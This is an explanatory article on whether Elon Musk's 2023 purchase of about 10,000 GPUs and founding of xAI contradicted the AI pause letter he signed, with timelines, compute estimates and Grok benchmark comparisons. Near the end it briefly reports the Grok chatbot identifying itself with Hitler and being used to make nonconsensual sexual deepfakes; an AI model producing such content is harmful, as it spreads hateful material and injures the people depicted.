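# Elon Musk's 2023 GPU purchase for Twitter and the AI pause letter

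## What the pause letter asked for, and Musk's position when he signed it

In April 2023 Business Insider reported that Elon Musk had bought about 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips companies use to train AI models, for a generative AI project at Twitter, which he owned. A few weeks earlier he had signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A state filing soon showed that he had incorporated his own AI company, X.AI Corp. (xAI), before the letter appeared. Critics called him a hypocrite. Some said he was doing what he had asked others to stop doing, some that he wanted a rival to pause while he caught up, and some that he hadn't disclosed his own company when he signed.

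### Chips, models and training runs

A GPU is a chip that does many calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on a screen, where millions of points need much the same arithmetic at once, and AI turned out to need similar arithmetic.

A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is an AI system trained to predict and produce text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. The program measures how far off those probabilities were, then adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The whole process is called a training run, and for a large model it takes weeks or months. The amount of calculation involved, counted in arithmetic operations,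 is called "compute".

Training a large model on one chip would take too long to be useful. A job that would keep a single GPU busy for 80 years would take a thousand GPUs about a month if they shared the work perfectly. In practice it takes longer, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Developers therefore buy GPUs by the thousand, and outsiders use the size of the order to guess the size of the model. Kahn (2023) observed in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, a Fortune report on the letter, that more capable recent models had tended to be larger and to need a larger number of specialised chips for training.

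Someone who has no language model yet and buys thousands of GPUs for a generative AI project probably plans to train one. The purchase alone doesn't prove this, because companies also need GPUs to run finished models for their users, and social networks can use them to rank posts.

### The terms of the letter

The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded it in 2014. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), calls on "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the same month the letter was published.

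"All AI labs" has no exception for small labs, new ones, or labs belonging to a signatory. A few days later, Future of Life Institute staff interpreted the phrase more narrowly in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), writing that the request was addressed to "a very small pool of actors who possess this capability" and concerned only frontier runs by the largest developers. The letter's wording therefore covers a new AI company that has never trained a large model, but the FAQ's narrower reading does not. Because the FAQ opens with a disclaimer that it need not reflect the signatories' views, it is good evidence of what the drafters meant but weaker evidence of what Musk thought he was endorsing.

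The letter called for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but Kahn pointed out that it didn't define a model's power. The FAQ answered that most researchers accept the total computation in a training run as a good proxy, so a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold", but it gave no number. Elsewhere, it described the pause as covering models "larger" than GPT-4, which is a different measure, since a smaller model trained for longer can outperform a larger one. OpenAI had kept both GPT-4's size and its training compute secret, so outsiders could only estimate where a threshold at GPT-4's level would fall.

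The drafters wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. They did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. They also did not address the case that arose, in which the labs declined, governments did nothing, and each signatory with an interest in AI had to decide alone what to do. In the FAQ, they explained that they wanted everyone included because they believed the leading labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. By that reasoning, one lab stopping alone would achieve much less. The signatories were calling on labs to pause, and the text contains no pledge about their own conduct.

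Labs and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside experts would audit the protocols. The institute conceded in the FAQ that the wider programme would take longer than six months.

The letter called for "a stepping back from the dangerous race" towards ever larger and less predictable models, not a halt to AI development in general. It also called for more work on existing systems to make them more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. According to the FAQ, companies could keep selling what they had already put on the market.

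The letter mentions computing hardware twice but doesn't ask anyone to stop buying it. It quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that at some point the most advanced efforts might need to agree to limit how fast their compute grew, and adds, "That point is now." Later, it lists measures that developers should work out with policymakers, including oversight and tracking of "large pools of computational capability", watermarks for AI-generated content, an auditing system, legal liability for harm done by AI, and public money for safety research.

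The letter also says that decisions about whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". That phrase was meant for the heads of the AI labs, but it describes Musk at least as well.

### The two dates, and the signatories

The institute's copy of the letter gives its publication date as 22 March 2023, but the public heard of it about a week later. Kahn's report went up early on 29 March, and DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023) said the letter was published that day. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, says he also signed on 29 March.

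An embargo probably explains the gap. The institute wrote in its FAQ that it had been holding the letter back when someone shared it on social media too early. So 22 March is best taken as the date of the document and 29 March as the day it became news. The incorporation of xAI is dated 9 March, 13 days before the first date and 20 before the second. Musk's signature is undated, though his name was on the list by the 29th. He could have signed on any day that week, or even a little before it, so what he knew and planned when he signed can't be tied to an exact day.

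The reported number of signatures depends on the date. On 29 March, Narayan, Hu and colleagues reported more than 1,000 in the Reuters story *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing ‘risks to society’*, and Kahn reported more than 1,100. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gives a total of over 1,800 by Friday, 31 March. The institute's FAQ, first published the same day, lists over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. Those figures are inconsistent with Reuters' total unless the institute revised the page later, as it had said it would. The copy of the letter from 5 May records 27,565 signatures, and Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* gives a number above 30,000.

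Vice reported that some of the notable early signatures were fake, and the institute admitted that people had maliciously added others before it was ready to publish the list. It said it had since checked everyone at the top. Musk's signature is not in doubt. Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* that Musk told a Paris conference in June 2023 he had never expected anyone to agree to a pause but had wanted to call for one "for the record".

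Academics dominate the institute's list of prominent signatories. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, comes first, followed by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The list also includes the economist Daron Acemoglu, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the politician Andrew Yang and several research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI lab. A spokesperson for the institute told Reuters that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had not signed.

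Some signatories ran AI companies. Emad Mostaque was CEO of Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Connor Leahy was CEO of Conjecture, another AI lab. Musk is listed as "CEO of SpaceX, Tesla & Twitter".

Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. The institute says in its FAQ that its staff wrote the text in consultation with experts such as Bengio and Russell and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits, and that the other signatories learned of it only when asked to sign. The institute had an obvious interest in saying so, given what people were already alleging about Musk's motives, but the two statements agree and no evidence has surfaced against them.

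Opinion on the letter split at once. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the moratorium "a terrible idea" that only governments could enforce, and thought it would be anti-competitive for them to do so. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher whose work the letter cited, told Reuters that it put speculative dangers ahead of harms already under way. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who signed, thought the letter imperfect but right in spirit. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work was also cited, told Reuters that it was "pretty rich" for Musk to have signed a warning about AI-generated propaganda when misinformation had reportedly risen on Twitter since he took it over. That was on 31 March, so people were accusing Musk of hypocrisy over the letter well before anyone reported that he had bought GPUs.

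### Musk in March 2023

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab in 2015 and was its biggest initial donor, Kahn wrote, then broke with it and left its board in 2018. By early 2023 he was publicly attacking its decision to set up a for-profit arm and take billions of dollars from Microsoft. A pause on anything stronger than GPT-4 would have first affected OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4, and Musk had a quarrel with the company regardless of his views on safety.

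He also had businesses that could use AI. His car company, Tesla, relied on it for its driver-assistance system, as Narayan and colleagues noted, and he had owned Twitter since October 2022.

Musk had been warning about AI since at least 2014, which counts against the idea that he invented the concern in 2023 to suit his business. *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (socalTECH, 2015) recalled that he had likened AI to "summoning the demon" in October 2014. He has also said that he used his only one-on-one meeting with Barack Obama, then president, to argue for regulating AI (Fortune, 2023), though he told that story in April 2023, after the letter. At the start of March 2023 he was calling AI "quite dangerous technology" (Mollman, *Elon Musk says A.I. is ‘quite dangerous technology’*, 2 March 2023), and he incorporated xAI one week later. A sincere fear of AI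 is compatible with wanting to build it, and Musk had already combined the two at OpenAI.

Musk had also funded the letter's publisher. In January 2015, just after attending a conference that the institute had organised, he pledged it $10 million for a worldwide programme of research grants on keeping AI beneficial. CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk that Musk also advised, announced the gift on 15 January and said that most of it would pay for technical research. The institute posted its own notice, Galef's *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (2015), a week later. In the announcement carried by Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk said he agreed with leading researchers that AI safety was important.

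*Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022) reported a second gift, revealed in a tax filing. The Musk Foundation gave the institute $4 million in 2021, out of about $160 million in donations to nonprofits that year. Musk was by then an adviser to the institute, and Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* still described him as an external adviser when the letter came out.

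How much the Future of Life Institute depended on Musk was disputed within days. Narayan and colleagues, citing the European Union's transparency register, wrote that it was "primarily funded" by the Musk Foundation and two other charitable funders. Reuters then corrected its 31 March story to call the foundation "a major donor" rather than the primary one. The correction looks right. On its current funding page, *Finances*, the institute credits Musk with the seed money for its first grant programme but names the programmer Vitalik Buterin as its largest donor by far. In 2021, Buterin gave cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million, while Musk gave $4 million.

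Musk was an early and generous donor to the institute, but by 2023 it could have managed comfortably without him. It now refuses donations from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any task), and its list of such companies includes Musk's own.

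## The GPU purchase and the founding of xAI: what was reported and what is documented

### The Insider report

On 11 April 2023, 13 days after the pause letter became news, Business Insider reported that Musk had bought about 10,000 GPUs for an AI project inside Twitter. Other outlets soon retold the story, and their versions agree on the main points. The chips would go into one of Twitter's two remaining data centres, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. The project involved a large language model and was at an early stage.

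Insider named none of its sources, but there were at least two, judging by the account in Tom's Hardware, a computing news site. One said the project was still in its initial phase. The other took the purchase of so much computing power as a sign that Musk meant to go through with it. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project* explains that Twitter had little reason to spend so much on data-centre GPUs if it didn't plan to use them for AI. That inference is fair, but relying on it suggests the source may not have seen the plans. Deccan Herald reported that Twitter answered a request for comment with a poop emoji, which had become its usual reply under Musk.

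There is better evidence for the hiring than for the chip purchase. Tom's Hardware named two engineers Twitter had recruited from DeepMind, Igor Babuschkin and Manuel Kroiss. Engadget put the hiring more than a month before the report, in early March or sooner. *Elon Musk Ramps Up A.I. Efforts, Even as He Warns of Dangers* (The New York Times, 2023) also cited two people familiar with the hiring who said Twitter had taken on two DeepMind researchers. In July, xAI's public team list included Babuschkin.

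Nobody seemed to know what Twitter would do with the model, though Insider suggested that it might improve search or help rebuild the advertising business. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, said it was unclear whether Musk had bought the chips himself or through Twitter, and that the sources had not named a supplier. It listed Atlanta and Oregon as the likely sites, since Musk had closed Twitter's third data centre, in Sacramento, on Christmas Eve 2022.

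Tom's Hardware thought Atlanta was the more likely of the two. Without knowing the chip model, it guessed that Twitter would use Nvidia's newer H100 or something similar, which it described as several times faster than the A100 OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT. So even if the figure of 10,000 is exactly right, the total computing power could vary several-fold depending on the chip.

Some coverage also gave larger numbers. The web address of the Tom's Hardware article contains "tens of thousands", but the article gives approximately 10,000. A summary of the Engadget article on the aggregator TechFeed gives 100,000, ten times the figure in the article. Neither larger number has its own source, and both are presumably mistakes.

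### What 10,000 chips would cost

The reported price doesn't sit easily with the reported quantity. The FPS Review's *Elon Musk Purchases 10,000 GPUs for New Generative-AI Project at Twitter* valued Nvidia's A100 at $10,000 each, which gives

10,000 chips × $10,000 per chip = $100 million.

Most people would not call that "tens of millions", but a bulk discount could close the gap. At $8,000 a chip, the total falls to $80 million, and Tom's Hardware noted that companies buying thousands of units pay special rates.

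The gap is much wider for H100s. Tom's Hardware first wrote that an H100 could cost "north of $10,000" from a retailer such as CDW. Its follow-up, *'Everyone and Their Dog is Buying GPUs,' Musk Says*, quoted CDW's price as up to $30,603, with cards selling for over $40,000 on eBay. At $30,603 each, ten thousand H100s would cost about $306 million. A total below $100 million would have required a discount of more than two thirds, at a time when buyers in a hurry were paying a premium. These sums cover only the chips, and a working cluster also needs servers, networking and cooling.

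The sources may have been vague about the money, known only of a first payment, or counted chips that Twitter had reserved but not yet paid for. The explanation that requires the fewest extra assumptions is that Twitter bought A100s at a discount. That would also have suited its finances, since Data Center Dynamics noted that as of March the company was reportedly $70 million behind on its payments to Amazon's cloud business, roughly what the GPUs may have cost.

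### The missing date

None of these accounts says when Musk or Twitter placed the order. The report appeared on 11 April, which is only the latest possible date for the purchase. Engadget wrote that Musk had "recently" bought the chips, which could mean a few days or a couple of months earlier. Several outlets nevertheless wrote as if he bought them after the letter. Data Center Dynamics called the decision to buy "somewhat unexpected" after Musk's signature. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk setting up generative-AI project at Twitter, report claims* placed his decision to launch into AI "just over a week" after he signed.

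Musk more likely decided to buy the chips, and perhaps signed the contract, before the letter became public on 29 March. The whole purchase could have come afterwards, but Musk would have had to decide on it and agree terms for 10,000 chips that many other companies wanted, and word of it would have had to reach Insider, all within 13 days. The engineers who were going to use the chips had also probably been at Twitter since early March, and it would be odd to hire them and only start thinking about hardware a month later. This is a guess from the timing, because none of the reporting produced an invoice or a contract.

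It is equally unclear what became of the chips. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that X, formerly Twitter, was sharing a data centre in Fulton County, Georgia, with xAI. The county contains most of Atlanta, so the location fits Tom's Hardware's guess about the 2023 purchase. During negotiations over the site, xAI had said it would use the centre at least partly to train its language model, Grok. However, the documents describe new equipment and do not link it to the 2023 purchase.

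### What Musk confirmed, and the Financial Times report

Within days, Musk confirmed part of the story in an interview on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio feature. Asked about the report of 10,000 GPUs, he said that "everyone and their dog" seemed to be buying GPUs, and added, "Twitter and Tesla are certainly buying GPUs." Tom's Hardware reported the exchange but doesn't identify the interview. It may have been the one he gave to the BBC's James Clayton on 12 April, which Fortune (2023) says also went out on Spaces.

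Musk's remark establishes that Twitter was buying GPUs, but he neither confirmed nor disputed the figure of 10,000, and he didn't mention a date or a language model. His point about everyone else was fair, since Tom's Hardware reported that Microsoft and Oracle had bought tens of thousands of A100s and H100s in the preceding quarters. He used the present tense around two weeks after the letter came out, so whenever Twitter placed the original order, he had not halted its purchases because of the letter. His admission about Tesla matters less, because Tesla needed GPUs for its driver-assistance software anyway.

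Insider had described a project inside Twitter, but on 14 April the Financial Times, also citing unnamed people, reported that Musk was planning a separate start-up to rival OpenAI. The people said he was assembling researchers and engineers and talking to investors in Tesla and SpaceX about funding. The start-up might train its model on Twitter's posts and use Tesla's computing resources, the newspaper reported. According to TTNews' *Elon Musk Plans Startup to Rival OpenAI, Report Says*, a Bloomberg story about the report, he had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for the start-up, and that news helped lift Nvidia's shares. NBC Connecticut relayed the same claim.

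These could be two orders, but they are more likely one order that different people described differently. Babuschkin is the leading recruit in both accounts, and he ended up at xAI. Musk controlled both companies and may not have decided by early April which would own what. If it was one order, two outlets heard about it in the same week, apparently from different people, and between the two reports Musk confirmed that Twitter was buying GPUs. That is good evidence that a large purchase took place. But the figure of 10,000 comes only from Insider's sources, since the retellings of the Financial Times report just say "thousands".

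### The Nevada filing

Public records document the founding of xAI, so this part of the account doesn't rely on unnamed sources. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a page from Nevada's online business portal printed on 14 April, lists X.AI Corp. as a for-profit corporation formed on 9 March 2023. The state received two documents that day, the articles of incorporation and an "initial list", Nevada's term for a new company's list of officers and directors.

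The filing history doesn't list any people. Reporters, first at The Wall Street Journal, found the names in the underlying documents. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk reportedly seeking to launch AI startup* (2023) relayed the Journal's findings on 14 April that Musk was the only director and Jared Birchall, who ran his family office, was the secretary. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* gives the same two names and locates the company in Las Vegas. Both outlets mention that X.AI had authorised the sale of 100 million shares, which is the maximum the company could issue and doesn't mean that anyone had invested.

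X.AI Corp. was legally separate from X Corp., the similarly named company into which Musk had recently merged Twitter. If Twitter bought the GPUs, X.AI Corp. did not, even though Musk was in charge of both.

The Nevada record shows that xAI was incorporated before Musk signed the letter, but accounts still get the order wrong. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a lawyer asked him about the letter and his company, and one live blog, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, reported that he had signed "shortly before he incorporated his own xAI".

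Musk's own words suggest that the filing was more than a placeholder to reserve a company name. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, recalls that Musk texted him in March about important matters they could discuss only in person. They met in Austin at the house of Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink. Musk said there that he needed to focus on making AI safe and added, "That's why I'm starting an AI company." Isaacson doesn't give the day, so the conversation could have come shortly before or after the letter.

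Zilis had also served on OpenAI's board, and her text messages became evidence at the trial. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes her telling a friend that she had to resign because Musk's "effort has become well known", and describing it as a "competitive effort" that would recruit from OpenAI. So Zilis, who was very close to Musk, regarded his company as a real competitor while she was still on OpenAI's board, though her messages don't mention chips.

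### From the first reports to the launch

The first press reports of Musk's plans predate both xAI and the pause letter. On 28 February, Prakash (2023), in *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the ‘woke’ A.I. company*, relayed a report that he was working on a competitor to OpenAI. At the start of March, Musk suggested in a tweet that Twitter would use its own data to train something like ChatGPT, The New York Times later reported. He called for AI regulation at a Tesla investor event the same day. Isaacson puts the Twitter archive at more than a trillion posts, with 500 million added every day, and quotes Musk as saying that he realised its value for AI only after he had bought Twitter.

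After the Insider report, Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson, in an interview dated 13 April, that he would build "TruthGPT", which he called "a maximum-truth-seeking A.I." Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) reported the plan on 18 April. That same month, according to Isaacson, he gave Babuschkin's team three goals: to build a bot that completes programmers' code, a chatbot to compete with OpenAI's GPT series, and eventually an artificial general intelligence that could reason and pursue truth. The chatbot is much the same project that Insider's sources had described at Twitter a few days or weeks earlier, which makes their account of its purpose more believable.

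Citing three people, The New York Times reported on 27 April that Musk was in talks with Jimmy Ba, a University of Toronto professor known for a popular algorithm for training AI systems, about building X.AI together. Neither man responded to the newspaper's questions. Musk announced the company on 12 July with a website that listed 12 men, including himself. Fortune (2023) noted that most of them had worked at Google or DeepMind.

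In the timeline below, "documented" means a public record or publication shows the event, and "confirmed by Musk" means he said it on the record. The remaining entries rely on unnamed sources.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Press reports that Musk is working on a rival to OpenAI | Unnamed sources, relayed by Prakash |
| Start of March | Musk suggests that Twitter will train a ChatGPT-like system on its own data | Confirmed by Musk, in a tweet |
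| Early March or sooner | Twitter hires two DeepMind researchers | Unnamed sources |
| 9 March | X.AI Corp. comes into existence in Nevada | Documented, state record |
| March or soon after | Musk tells Isaacson that he is starting an AI company | Confirmed by Musk |
| 22 March | Date printed on the pause letter | Documented |
| 29 March | The letter becomes news, with Musk among the signatories | Documented |
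| Unknown, no later than 11 April | Musk or Twitter buys about 10,000 GPUs | Unnamed sources, in the Insider report of 11 April |
| Mid-April | Musk says that Twitter and Tesla are buying GPUs | Confirmed by Musk |
| 13 April | Musk describes TruthGPT in an interview with Carlson | Confirmed by Musk |
| 14 April | The Financial Times reports a planned start-up and thousands of Nvidia chips | Unnamed sources |
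| 14 April | Press reports name Musk and Birchall from the Nevada filing | Documented |
| 27 April | The New York Times reports talks between Musk and Ba | Unnamed sources |
| 12 July | Musk launches xAI publicly with a team of 12 | Documented and confirmed by Musk |

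## Did buying the GPUs contradict the letter?

A hypocrite holds other people to a standard, usually takes some credit for it, and exempts himself. A driver who speeds is a hypocrite only if he also condemns other people for speeding. Someone who changes his mind and admits it isn't a hypocrite. People can also want everyone to do something without being willing to do it alone. A voter who supports higher taxes doesn't usually send the treasury extra money, and few people would call her a hypocrite, because her donation would achieve very little and she would pay her share if the law changed.

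Mollman reported that Musk was still saying "I think we should pause" in June 2023, so he hadn't changed his mind. Either he exempted himself from his own standard, or he was in much the same position as the voter.

### The accusation in April 2023

The technology press mostly treated the contradiction as obvious. Wickens wrote in *Calling for a pause on AI experimentation then spending millions on GPUs* that Musk was "taking up the very sceptre he attempted to block". SlashGear's *Elon Musk Just Slammed AI Tech* said that buying thousands of GPUs and hiring staff "hardly sounds like a call against the further development" of AI. The headline on Fortune's TruthGPT story said Musk's plan came "just weeks after calling for A.I. development to be stalled".

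None of these pieces spells out an argument, but they seem to rely on something like this:

1. Musk asked every AI lab to stop training large models for six months.
2. By buying 10,000 GPUs for a language model, he did what he had asked the labs to stop doing.
3. Someone who asks everyone to stop doing something should stop doing it himself, whether or not the others do.

The letter Musk signed asked for a stop to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. SlashGear described it too broadly as a call to halt "all further training", which would have ruled out training any language model at Twitter. Under the letter's actual wording, Musk could buy as many chips as he liked and train a model on them, as long as it was no more powerful than GPT-4.

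### Could 10,000 GPUs have trained a model beyond GPT-4?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, based on the hardware and the length of the run, and labels the estimate low-precision. It is convenient to round it to 2 × 10²⁵. The time that a cluster needs is then

days = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × 86,400 seconds per day).

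Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, so 35% is a cautious assumption. An A100's peak is 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers use for training, according to the forum post *GPT-4 Predictions*. For 10,000 A100s, that gives

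2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 86,400) ≈ 212 days.

An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second, which brings the time down to 67 days. *GPT-4 Predictions* assumed a larger advantage for the H100, about four times the speed of an A100, which would shorten the run to 53 days.

| Utilisation | 10,000 A100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 247 days | 78 days |
| 35% | 212 days | 67 days |
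| 50% | 148 days | 47 days |

If the GPUs were H100s, Twitter could have finished a training run the size of GPT-4's within six months (about 183 days), with months to spare. If they were A100s, it would have needed about 41% utilisation to finish in that time, and even 50% would have left only five weeks to take delivery, install everything and get the software working. So the answer depends on the chip model, which nobody reported, though the price is weak evidence for A100s.

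Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, puts the original GPT-4 run at 90 to 100 days. At 35% utilisation, a run of that length would have needed between 21,000 and 24,000 A100s. If Musk bought A100s, he had less than half as many as OpenAI had needed to train GPT-4, which was already finished.

All of these times are minimums, because the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a model that matched it was allowed. But a lab that started a larger run in June 2023 would have gone against the letter from the first day, even if the run had lasted until the following spring. The calculation shows what the chips made possible, but whether Musk broke the letter's terms depends on what his engineers trained.

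### What xAI trained

xAI released its first model in November 2023. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), dated 3 November, the company wrote that it had developed Grok-1 over the previous four months and called the product "the best we could do with 2 months of training". It had first trained a smaller prototype, Grok-0, after Musk announced the company in July. Counting from the date on the letter, a six-month pause would have ended on 22 September. Grok-0 probably falls inside that period, and so do the first weeks of Grok-1's training.

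The dates would matter only if one of these models had been more powerful than GPT-4, and by xAI's own account neither was. The company published these scores:

| Test | Grok-0 | Grok-1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (school maths word problems) | 56.8% | 62.9% | 92.0% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 65.7% | 73.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval (completing Python code) | 39.7% | 63.2% | 67% |
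| MATH (harder school maths) | 15.7% | 23.9% | 42.5% |
| Hungarian school-leaving exam in maths, 2023 | 37% | 59% | 68% |

Companies tend to publish comparisons that flatter their products, so xAI is probably telling the truth when it reports that its model scored below GPT-4 on every test. The gap in coding is small, and most of the gaps in maths are large.

Grok-1 also falls short of GPT-4 on compute, the measure that the Future of Life Institute preferred. xAI wrote that only models trained with significantly more data and compute, such as GPT-4, had beaten it. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, and Grok-1 isn't one of them. This is consistent with the reported purchase if the chips were A100s. Running 10,000 A100s for two months at 35% utilisation would give about 5.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of GPT-4's total. The same number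 of H100s would have given about 1.8 × 10²⁵, enough to put Grok-1 on the list. This is weak evidence, since nobody has confirmed that xAI trained Grok-1 on those chips.

So Musk didn't break the letter's terms, but he deserves little credit for this. xAI stayed below GPT-4 because it had started late, and nothing in its announcement suggests it was holding back. The company was already preparing its "next jump", with training runs on tens of thousands of chips. Grok-2, released in August 2024, is the first xAI model that Epoch AI places above GPT-4 in training compute, at 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations. Its estimate for Grok-3 is 4.6 × 10²⁶, about 22 times GPT-4's total.

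### The race

The critics' argument is stronger when it rests on the letter's purpose rather than its terms. The drafters were worried about competition, and the Future of Life Institute wrote in the letter that the labs were in "an out-of-control race" to build stronger systems. A new company with a rich owner makes such a race worse even if its first model is mediocre, because it bids for the same scarce chips, hires researchers from the same few labs, and gives the leaders another reason not to slow down. Two days after xAI's launch, Musk called it "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, according to McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*.

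The letter also sets a standard with no time limit: developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. The labs never agreed on the safety protocols that would have justified such confidence, so by this standard Grok-2 and Grok-3 came too early. So did every model beyond GPT-4 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have trained, but unlike Musk, the heads of those companies hadn't signed the letter.

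At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Stuart Russell, one of the letter's most prominent signatories, similarly testified that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, ABC7 News reported. Musk's lawyers had called Russell as an expert witness, at $5,000 an hour.

### Pause together, or compete

Musk's defence is that stopping alone would have been pointless. He put it most clearly on Twitter Spaces on 12 July 2023, the day he launched xAI. He said he would "press pause" on advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way", according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*.

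Musk may have ranked three outcomes. The best was that every lab would pause, including his own. The second best was that nobody would pause and he would have a lab. The worst was that nobody would pause and he would have no lab, leaving OpenAI and Google to decide how the technology turned out. Someone with this ranking would sign a letter calling for a universal pause, and would also buy GPUs if he expected the others to refuse. Doing both is consistent because he doesn't think he should pause regardless of what the others do, just as a voter can want higher taxes for everyone without volunteering to pay more alone.

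The drafters' point about competitive pressure helps Musk's case. People outside the institute saw the same difficulty. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it "sort of a collective action problem", Mollman reported, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued that if the research didn't happen in the United States, it would happen in China. Musk also correctly predicted that nobody would agree to a pause.

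The comparison with the voter fails in one respect. The heads of the existing labs would have had to give up a great deal by stopping work already under way while rivals carried on. Musk had no large language model in March 2023, so he only had to refrain from starting work on one, but he started anyway. A closer comparison would be someone who calls for a ban on fishing in a depleted lake and, expecting the ban to fail, buys his first boat. He may still have a good reason, but he has to explain why his fishing there is better for the lake, not just point out that everyone else is fishing.

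Musk offered an explanation as early as April 2023, when he told Tucker Carlson that OpenAI with Microsoft and Google DeepMind were "the two heavyweights" and that he would create another option, although it was starting very late, according to TheWrap. In the same interview, he said that TruthGPT "might be the best path to safety", according to Inquirer Technology's *Elon Musk says he will start 'TruthGPT' AI* (2023). He reasoned that an AI that wants to understand the universe would find humanity interesting and so be less likely to destroy it. In July he added that he preferred this to programming morality directly into a model, because somebody would have to choose whose morality to use and the result might flip into its opposite.

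This is a weak reason to enter a race he considered potentially catastrophic. Curiosity about something doesn't imply concern for its welfare, since biologists find mice interesting and still dissect them. Grok's record also doesn't suggest that xAI has found a safer way to build AI. Pearl (2026), in *Not 'Used to Losing'*, recalls the "MechaHitler" episode, in which the chatbot identified itself with Hitler, and the nonconsensual sexual deepfakes that people made with it.

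The order of events is also awkward for Musk, because a fallback normally comes after the first plan has failed, and he incorporated xAI before the letter was published. His remark that he never expected agreement would explain this, since he could have planned for the refusal. But it also makes his signature weaker evidence of what he was prepared to do. He could have announced in March 2023 that his new company would join any pause the leading labs agreed to. His signature arguably implied this, because "all AI labs" would have included his own, but nobody could have held him to a promise on behalf of a company they hadn't heard of.

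### What Musk has said and done since

If Musk wants a joint slowdown and competes only because he can't get one, he should welcome any serious proposal for one and do his part when that requires little sacrifice. The three years since the letter provide some evidence on this.

Musk's defence is the same as in 2023, but his tone has become more fatalistic and he expresses much less regret. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that he thought AI would "most likely" turn out well but wanted to be there to see it either way. He had said much the same in June 2023. In July 2026 he told The Economist's editor that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI" and that one could "be sad about it or join the club", according to *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (The News International, 2026).

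A month later he addressed the staff of Cursor, a coding start-up that SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company, had just bought for $60 billion. He told them that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, a report in The Information that relied on five unnamed insiders. Pearl's summary of the report adds that Musk expected AI models to become too advanced for humans to control, and that he thought SpaceX therefore had to "build the technology before other companies did". The quotation is The Information's paraphrase and may not be his exact words.

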